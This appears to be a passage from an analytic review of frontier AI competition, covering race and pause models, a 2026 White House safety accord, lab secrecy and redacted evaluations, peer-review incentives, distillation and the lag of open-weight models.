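The threat works less well when firms can hide their progress. Suppose firms see only each other's released models, which are six months behind the internal ones. If g is one half, a firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is between the two thresholds and never rises above the higher one, cooperation can survive only up to a certain lag. They suggest that an outside evaluator with access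 to internal models could shorten the lag.

But faster detection does not always help. In a second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a very long delay, both may race until disaster is certain.

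In the next version of the model, each firm can suspect that its rival will never stop. With low trust, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, quicker detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again.

Information about rivals can also be harmful when labs decide only once. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied teams that trade safety for speed and found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, and no later chance to respond if the rival holds back. Knowing a rival's position can therefore intensify a race, even though being able to see and respond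 to its decisions can restrain one. Fudenberg and Koh's models show which of these conditions matter, but neither gives a calibrated estimate, in months, of how quickly AI labs would need to detect each other's moves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). The text, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies commit to four layers of control:

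- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

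The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

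The accord sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But racing labs would respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research, and the takeoff period would shrink to about 16 months. A common rule with the same safety share would lower the probability to 4 percent.

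The faster race in this example is not very believable, because the labs leave no compute for customers. They can do this in the model only because their payoff excludes revenue from services. A real lab would lose income and probably investors. The narrower conclusion, that safety audits do not remove the advantage of arriving first, does not depend on this assumption.

Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden progress suggests that the accord could also help labs coordinate their pace. Regular meetings could help them agree on a pace, and external evaluators could tell each lab whether its rivals were keeping to it. But the accord contains no agreement on pace and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Gan also notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

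### Evidence that labs react to rivals

Lab executives' public statements fit these models, in which each lab would slow down only if the others did too. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. These statements are weak evidence of what labs would do, because an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that rivals have not agreed to.

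Release dates provide some evidence of how labs react to rivals. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Labs may also shorten their tests. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers of new OpenAI models had only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that competitive pressure was the reason. In April 2025, OpenAI also revised its safety framework so that it could change its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

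These cases support the claim that rivals affect labs' decisions, but they mostly concern decisions about finished models. A lab that releases a model a month early has not necessarily done its research any faster. Tests may also have become shorter because automated testing has improved or because successive models differ less.

Evidence on spending is harder to interpret. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, which is close to what Gan assumes for racing labs. However, a lab without rivals might use as much if it expected large returns from better models. Rapid growth in compute at several labs at once could also reflect either rivalry or expected returns. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing hiring and compute orders after an unexpected release at the releasing lab's closest competitors with those at labs that compete with it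 less.

Researchers could also estimate κ from customer data, by measuring how much business a lab gains for each month its model leads. The results are very sensitive to κ. When κ is 0.075, a month's lead improves a lab's odds by about 8 percent, and racing labs take 18 months. If the improvement were only about 4 percent, the same labs would cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent and take 29 months.

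## What researchers publish and what labs keep secret

If a month's lead wins customers, a lab that publishes a new method gives away part of its advantage. Companies have nevertheless published many AI papers and released a lot of software, because they also benefit from disclosure.

### Why a lab would give results away

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives several reasons why a firm might publish work that its competitors can use. AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because papers show their skill to peers and future employers. This probably matters most to talented young researchers, who have the most reputation to gain, so a lab that wants to hire them has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about scientific progress. A lab can also still profit from an idea it publishes, because competitors need time to copy it.

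An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it could not reach before. The company profits from its own deposits even if every other mining company copies the technique.

A company can benefit in a similar way from releasing software for free. By 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released platforms for building machine learning systems. Outsiders who use these platforms find faults and write additions. If enough of them adopt a platform, it becomes a standard. New employees then already know it, and other groups publish methods in a form the company can run immediately.

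The simpler case for secrecy is commercial, since AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Google published the transformer in 2017 and patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in an article for China Science Daily by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. In the same article, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasts AI companies with drug companies, whose patents protect their findings after publication.

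Labs also withhold work because someone might misuse it, and they can't take back a method or a set of weights once others have copied it. But secrecy doesn't make research safe. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a newspaper that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious safety problems.

### From conference papers to selective disclosure

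When Bostrom was writing, researchers at the largest AI companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. OpenAI warned in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019, it held back the largest version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it that November. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, training data and hardware, giving competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI.

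Other developers stayed more open. Barnett could trace the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in detail.

Some AI companies publish little in the scientific literature. In a preprint, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025, 许 reports. They found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company employee as first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. The unicorns led only about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40 percent of the citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

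These figures support the claim that most AI start-ups contribute little to the formal literature. They are weaker evidence of secrecy at the frontier. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not private companies. Many unicorns build products on other companies' models and may have few new methods to disclose. The totals also cover many years, so they don't show whether publication has fallen.

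In late 2026, two leading labs disclosed results from models they kept private. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from one such model, according to 字母榜's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can check these proofs and build on them, but a rival lab cannot learn from them how to train such a model. A model of the research community therefore needs to treat the disclosure of results separately from the disclosure of methods.

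The labs may be holding these models back for safety reasons as well as competitive ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubt whether some of the models can be released safely.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic also cited competition when it withheld evidence from a report by METR. In autumn 2026, the company gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help other AI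 developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot judge the missing evidence themselves. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

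In an earlier case, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

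The redactions soon became a political issue in Britain. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not stop Anthropic from showing the committee the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

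Labs and evaluators had already been negotiating over such limits. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. One proposal would ban evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets its past evaluators decide what to publish but keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

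If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, the company believes rivals could use what METR saw. This is some evidence that potential spillovers between leading labs are large. But a lab has reasons to exaggerate the value of its secrets, and nobody outside can compare the redacted evidence with what rivals already know.

### Two effects of openness

Openness can speed up progress by making each attempt more productive. In the programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see one another's solutions. Yin and Wang model this as the effect of access to the leading solution. They take the number of attempts as given, so their model doesn't cover whether people would invest as much if they had to share everything.

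Gan studies that decision in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's ideal form of open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from one shared frontier. Its speed depends on the average share of compute that the labs devote to capability research. With three labs, the incentives change as follows:

1. If one lab raises its research share by 3 percentage points, the average rises by 1 point and all three labs arrive earlier by the same amount.
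2. No lab gets ahead, so each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Extra research no longer wins customers from rivals.
3. The extra research brings forward the lab's own arrival and increases the shared danger in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs all of the added danger against its own benefit from arriving sooner. With separate frontiers, it would get the whole timing benefit of its research but count only a third of the industry's danger.
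4. The only remaining reason to hurry is the 0.25 percent a month that a lab loses through discounting, exactly as under a common rule.

The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, with a takeoff period of 69 months instead of 18.

This result depends on how Gan represents sharing. The shared frontier depends on the labs' average research share, so three labs that each devote 50 percent to research take 18 months whether they publish everything or nothing. The model therefore leaves out the gain from combining different discoveries. Yin and Wang estimate how much openness increases what a given number of attempts achieves, while Gan studies how much research the labs would choose to do.

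Adding the missing gain from publication to Gan's model has a limited effect. Suppose publication lets three labs progress as fast as one lab with three times the research compute. If each lab still devotes half its compute to research, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 to about 12.5 months. But if the labs can choose their research shares, then by Gan's reasoning they still choose a 69-month takeoff because of the danger of a faster one. Sharing only lets them reach that pace with a third of the research.

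Outside this ideal case, the net effect depends on how much openness raises productivity and how much labs cut their research. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. If openness makes research g times as fast for the same compute, labs would have to cut their research compute by a factor of g² to cancel the gain.

| Speed gain from openness at fixed compute | Cut in research compute that cancels it |
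|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 31% |
| 1.5-fold | 56% |
| 2-fold | 75% |
| 3-fold | 89% |

Real labs are unlikely to cut their research nearly as much as the labs in Gan's model do. The paper notes that real labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also use published findings. Even a short delay restores much of the reward for being first. With Gan's fitted value for the contest, a lab that arrives six months before two tied rivals has a 44 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

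If no lab could gain a lead, investors might also refuse to pay for the growth in compute that the model assumes. Progress would then slow for a reason unrelated to danger.

### Bostrom's earlier analysis

Bostrom had considered that possibility in 2017. He distinguished a rule that makes every developer more open from one developer's decision to share more. A general rule would spread existing techniques and reduce duplicated work, but it would also reduce the profits that pay for research. He concluded that it could either speed up or slow down progress.

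If one developer is more open, the others can still profit from their own secrets, so their investment is less likely to fall. Bostrom thought such openness would plausibly speed up progress, especially in basic research. He noted an exception in an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul, where a philanthropist's free inventions can crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows.

Bostrom worried that, in the longer term, openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities would narrow the gap between competitors as they approached advanced AI. A developer with a close rival may feel unable to use any safety method that causes delay. This seems to contradict Gan, who finds that openness ends the race.

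The two can be reconciled, because Bostrom's concern applies to openness that still lets a developer gain by finishing first. If labs publish most of their methods but keep the last few improvements private, they will have similar capabilities and can still get ahead. In Harris and Vickers's model, competitors work hardest when the gap between them is small. Partial openness could therefore produce a faster race than complete secrecy or complete openness, although none of these models tests that directly. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and thought outsiders should be able to contribute to a project's safety work.

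### How to tell which effect is larger

To compare the two effects, researchers need data on effort and productivity before and after a change in disclosure. Suppose a lab starts publishing previously secret methods. If making solutions visible has the larger effect, other labs should make larger efficiency gains per unit of research compute, and total research spending should hardly fall. If losing a lead has the larger effect, the publishing lab and its closest rivals should reduce hiring, compute orders or the share of compute they devote to capability research. Data on frontier progress alone would not be enough, because faster progress could come from either higher productivity or higher spending.

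A lab's own decision to publish is a poor experiment on the effects of publishing, because the lab may release a method only after rivals have found something similar. Leaks and legally required disclosures would be better, since the lab does not choose their timing. Researchers could also check how often labs had independently found the same method before one of them published it. If this happened often, earlier publication could have freed a lot of effort for other ideas.

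Labs already publish some of the data needed to model AI progress, such as job advertisements and model prices. The most useful figures, each lab's research compute and the efficiency gains from its own methods, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators like METR could collect these figures from several labs and publish only averages.

### Peer review as a filter

Other researchers may overlook or distrust a published result. In AI, conferences do much of the work of selecting which results deserve attention, through peer review, but the number of papers has grown very quickly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 11,600 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 valid ones for 2026. Reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, about 3.9 per paper. NeurIPS, another leading conference, had about 21,600 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted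 about a quarter.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study how this pressure might change research. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory work, with less predictable prospects. Reviewers either check a paper's claims carefully or rely on quick proxies for quality, such as good presentation or an automated score. Both people and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

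In the main example, an author gains 1 from an accepted paper. Acceptance-oriented work lowers the author's payoff by 0.1, and exploratory work lowers it by 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 65 percent of exploratory papers and 45 percent of acceptance-oriented ones, and these rates are swapped for proxy reviewers.

| Author's strategy | Payoff if all review is careful | Payoff if all review is by proxy |
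|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If y is the share of reviews by proxy, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4y, so it pays better once y exceeds a quarter. Acceptance-oriented work is assumed to increase reviewers' workload, which makes shortcuts more attractive. If x is the share of authors who do such work, proxy review has an advantage of −0.2 + 0.4x and pays better once x exceeds one half. People gradually switch to whichever strategy pays more:

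dx/dt = x(1 − x)(−0.1 + 0.4y)

dy/dt = ρ × y(1 − y)(−0.2 + 0.4x)

Here ρ (rho) is how quickly reviewers adjust relative to authors. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) make change slow when almost everyone already follows the same strategy.

Below both thresholds, exploration and careful review reinforce each other until nearly everyone adopts them. Above both, acceptance-oriented work and proxy review take over. If only one threshold has been passed, the outcome depends on the starting point and on ρ. Of the 1,681 starting points Liu and colleagues tested, 532 led to careful review when ρ was 1, and 642 did when ρ was 4.

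Conferences accept 65 percent of papers in both final states, so the change would not show up in acceptance rates. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented paper 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. This loss depends on the assumed values. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2 each, proxy review would increase scientific value.

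Faster paper writing can be enough to undermine careful review. Suppose acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one. Even with careful reviewers, the acceptance-oriented authors get 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploration. AI tools that write papers could create this speed advantage.

Conferences could respond by paying for independent checks or rewarding careful reviewers. In the example, a permanent policy of carefully auditing more than 75 percent of submissions would be enough to restore exploration and careful review. Temporary rewards can also work if they last until enough people have changed their behaviour that the new habits persist without them.

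Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. They chose the numbers for illustration, and time in the model does not correspond to months or years. Authors and reviewers each have only two strategies, and the model does not account for the fact that they are often the same people. The basic version sets no limit on the number of accepted papers. The bad outcome requires authors and reviewers to reinforce each other's shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both of their test cases moved to careful review.

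Evidence cited from other studies makes the risk plausible. In one adversarial test, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of papers with fabricated experiments. In another, an auditor looking for hidden flaws in AI-generated research was right 53.7 percent of the time when given only the manuscript, and 81.5 percent when also given records of the work. Papers that come with code and experiment logs are therefore easier to check as well as to build on.

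Peer review probably controls the spread of ideas less in AI than in many other fields, because researchers usually post papers online before a conference accepts them. Others can also test published code on a benchmark without waiting for reviewers. A decline in reviewing would mainly affect which work gets attention and which researchers get jobs. It would also make paper counts a less reliable measure of research input, since the number of papers could keep rising while the amount of useful knowledge in them fell.

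## How methods spread between labs and how fast followers catch up

Labs can learn from each other without waiting for peer-reviewed papers. A lab can study a rival's released models, train on their outputs, hire its staff, or see that an idea works. Different channels spread different things. A paper describes a method but not the practical skill of using it, whereas training on a rival's outputs can pass on an ability without revealing how the rival achieved it.

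### Papers, code and open weights

In May 2024, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. Its rival Moonshot used the technique in Kimi K2, released in July 2025. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveys ten open-weight designs from early 2026 and treats the technique as one of several familiar components. Moonshot took at most fourteen months to learn the technique and may have taken less, because a lab usually changes a model's basic design only when it trains a new one from scratch.

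Open weights save other developers the cost of training a base model themselves. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and by June two small companies, Nous Research and Arcee AI, had released a modified version called Hermes 2 Theta. Such reuse is common. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, identified 211 base models behind 770 entries on a public leaderboard of open-weight models. But weights do not show how their developer made them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

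### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The term originally meant matching the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train on that instead.

DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 is a well-documented example. DeepSeek also trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens (pieces of text). The table shows their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

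| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86 percent of the teacher's MATH score but only 36 percent of its AIME score, so a single benchmark can make distillation look much more or less effective than it is. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but he doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Followers' models still need to learn by trial and error, and leading labs can withhold their best models from potential copiers.

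Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its small R1 models.

Ho thinks that this much text could meaningfully improve a model, and that distillation is probably the most compelling explanation of how labs with little compute could try to keep up. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits the model's strength to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments.

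Anthropic's accusation and the newsletter's argument can both be right, because they concern different questions. A company's records can show that a rival collected outputs on a large scale, but not how much those outputs improved the rival's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the outputs.

### Staff and the knowledge that something works

Researchers who change employer take practical knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix helped create Meta's first Llama model, announced in February 2023. That spring they founded the French company Mistral AI with Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind, and Mistral released its first model in late September. A new company without people who had recently trained such a model would probably have needed longer, though any company could learn from Meta's published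 paper.

Hiring does not necessarily favour followers. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and leading labs also recruit heavily from universities.

A lab can also learn from a rival's success alone that something can be done, which Ho calls a "four minute mile" effect. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, but did not publish the training method. Alibaba followed with a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview after 77 days, and DeepSeek with R1 after 130 days. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25.

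These dates do not show how much the followers learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have started similar work earlier, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

An older case from biology is clearer. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's detailed paper appeared on the same day as the team's own, so the team knew the problem was solvable and had the outline, but could not have copied the details from that paper.

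### A simple catch-up equation

A community model can combine these channels into one number, k, the fraction of the gap that a follower closes each month. If L is the leader's capability score and F is the follower's, then:

F next month = F + k × (L − F)

Suppose the leader gains v points a month. The gap stops changing when the follower's monthly gain, k times the gap, equals v. In the long run, therefore:

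Gap = v ÷ k

Lag = gap ÷ v = 1 ÷ k

The follower's lag in months doesn't depend on the leader's speed. If the follower closes a quarter of the gap each month (k = 0.25), it ends up four months behind. If the leader gains 2 points a month, the gap settles at 8 points, where the follower closes 2 points a month and the leader adds 2. If the leader speeds up to 4 points a month, the gap grows to 16 points, but the follower still ends up four months behind.

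| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| Long run | 16.0 | 4.0 |

The lag even shrinks for a while, because the follower is still working through the progress the leader made during its slower period, while learning from a leader that now advances faster. The lag can therefore fall while the gap widens rapidly.

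When a capability grows exponentially, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in absolute terms, even if the leader's doubling time stays the same. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and found that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 7 hours. When closed models reach 24 hours, open-weight models at the same lag will reach about 14, and the gap will have doubled from 5 hours to 10.

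The equation leaves out the follower's own discoveries. If those add s points a month, the long-run gap becomes (v − s) ÷ k, so a lab's measured lag isn't enough to tell how much it relies on its own discoveries. If the leader gains 2 points a month, a follower with a k of 0.25 and no discoveries of its own ends up 8 points and four months behind, and so does one with a k of 0.125 that finds 1 point a month itself. If all the channels closed, the first would stop improving and the second would continue at half the leader's speed.

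### Measured lags of open-weight models

Most estimates of lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both. Epoch AI compares them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its *Open-weight models* also lists narrower comparisons, including of hacking skills and of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests of cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

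| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Broad index, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
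| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The rise from three to four months on Epoch AI's index is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also changed its method, averaging first over levels of capability and later over days. Both versions count an open-weight model as caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. Epoch AI calculates that requiring a higher score would have raised the 2026 figure from four months to six.

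The choice of test matters at least as much. On private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed by about 8 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers of open-weight models probably tune them more heavily to public tests. Testers also often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores, which could explain part of the difference.

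The lag can also differ between tasks in the same field. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026, but only matched one from November 2025 in longer simulated attacks on computer networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

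Public statements about the lag seem to conflict, perhaps because a model can be close on general tests and still far behind in hacking. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading US models on key benchmarks.

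Estimates of how long followers take to catch up can differ by months, even for one well-known model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released ten weeks later, had practically the same score on Epoch AI's index. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which averages four benchmarks, dates the catch-up to DeepSeek-V3 in December, more than seven months after GPT-4o.

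Unreleased models bias all these estimates, which measure the time between releases rather than the time between developers reaching the same capability. Suppose a closed lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight developer finishes an equally good model in July and releases it in August. The public lag is four months, but the second developer reached the capability six months after the first. The two-month error is the difference between how long each developer waited to release its model. Because leading closed labs hold back some of their best models, the published figures probably understate the true lag. Missing test results can have the opposite effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results for some of the newest open-weight models, which made the current gap look larger than it probably was.

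### How much comes from compute and how much from methods

A follower may trail because it lacks the leader's methods or because it has less compute. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these causes with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and estimated each model's training compute from its size and amount of training data. They then fitted this equation:

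ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the S-shaped relationship between compute and scores into a straight line. The period effect represents progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect represents proprietary advantage, which the paper calls "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

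Tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. Other effects can be converted into equivalent amounts of compute:

Compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, was 0.69 relative to the first, which means a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. Of the developers the paper highlights, Microsoft had the largest factor. Its models were about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same developer also varied greatly. After accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

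Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 47 percent remained as effects specific to individual models. Developer effects explained 14 to 18 percent in the main results. Shared progress explained only 3 to 10 percent, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included.

At the frontier, by contrast, compute accounts for roughly 80 to 90 percent of performance. Compute's share rose from 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period. The table breaks down the improvement between these two models and compares it with the change in the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent.

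| Contribution to log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier. Better methods explain how a much smaller model could reach the same modest score, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally.

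The exact frontier share is uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. Without such estimates, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute at the frontier grows about 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold. Compute is still the largest contributor, at +1.5 compared with +0.7 for shared progress. The study also leaves out reasoning models, and including the ten in the data makes frontier progress depend less on scale. Repeating the analysis with a mathematics benchmark gave broadly similar results, with a 73 percent share for compute at the later frontier.

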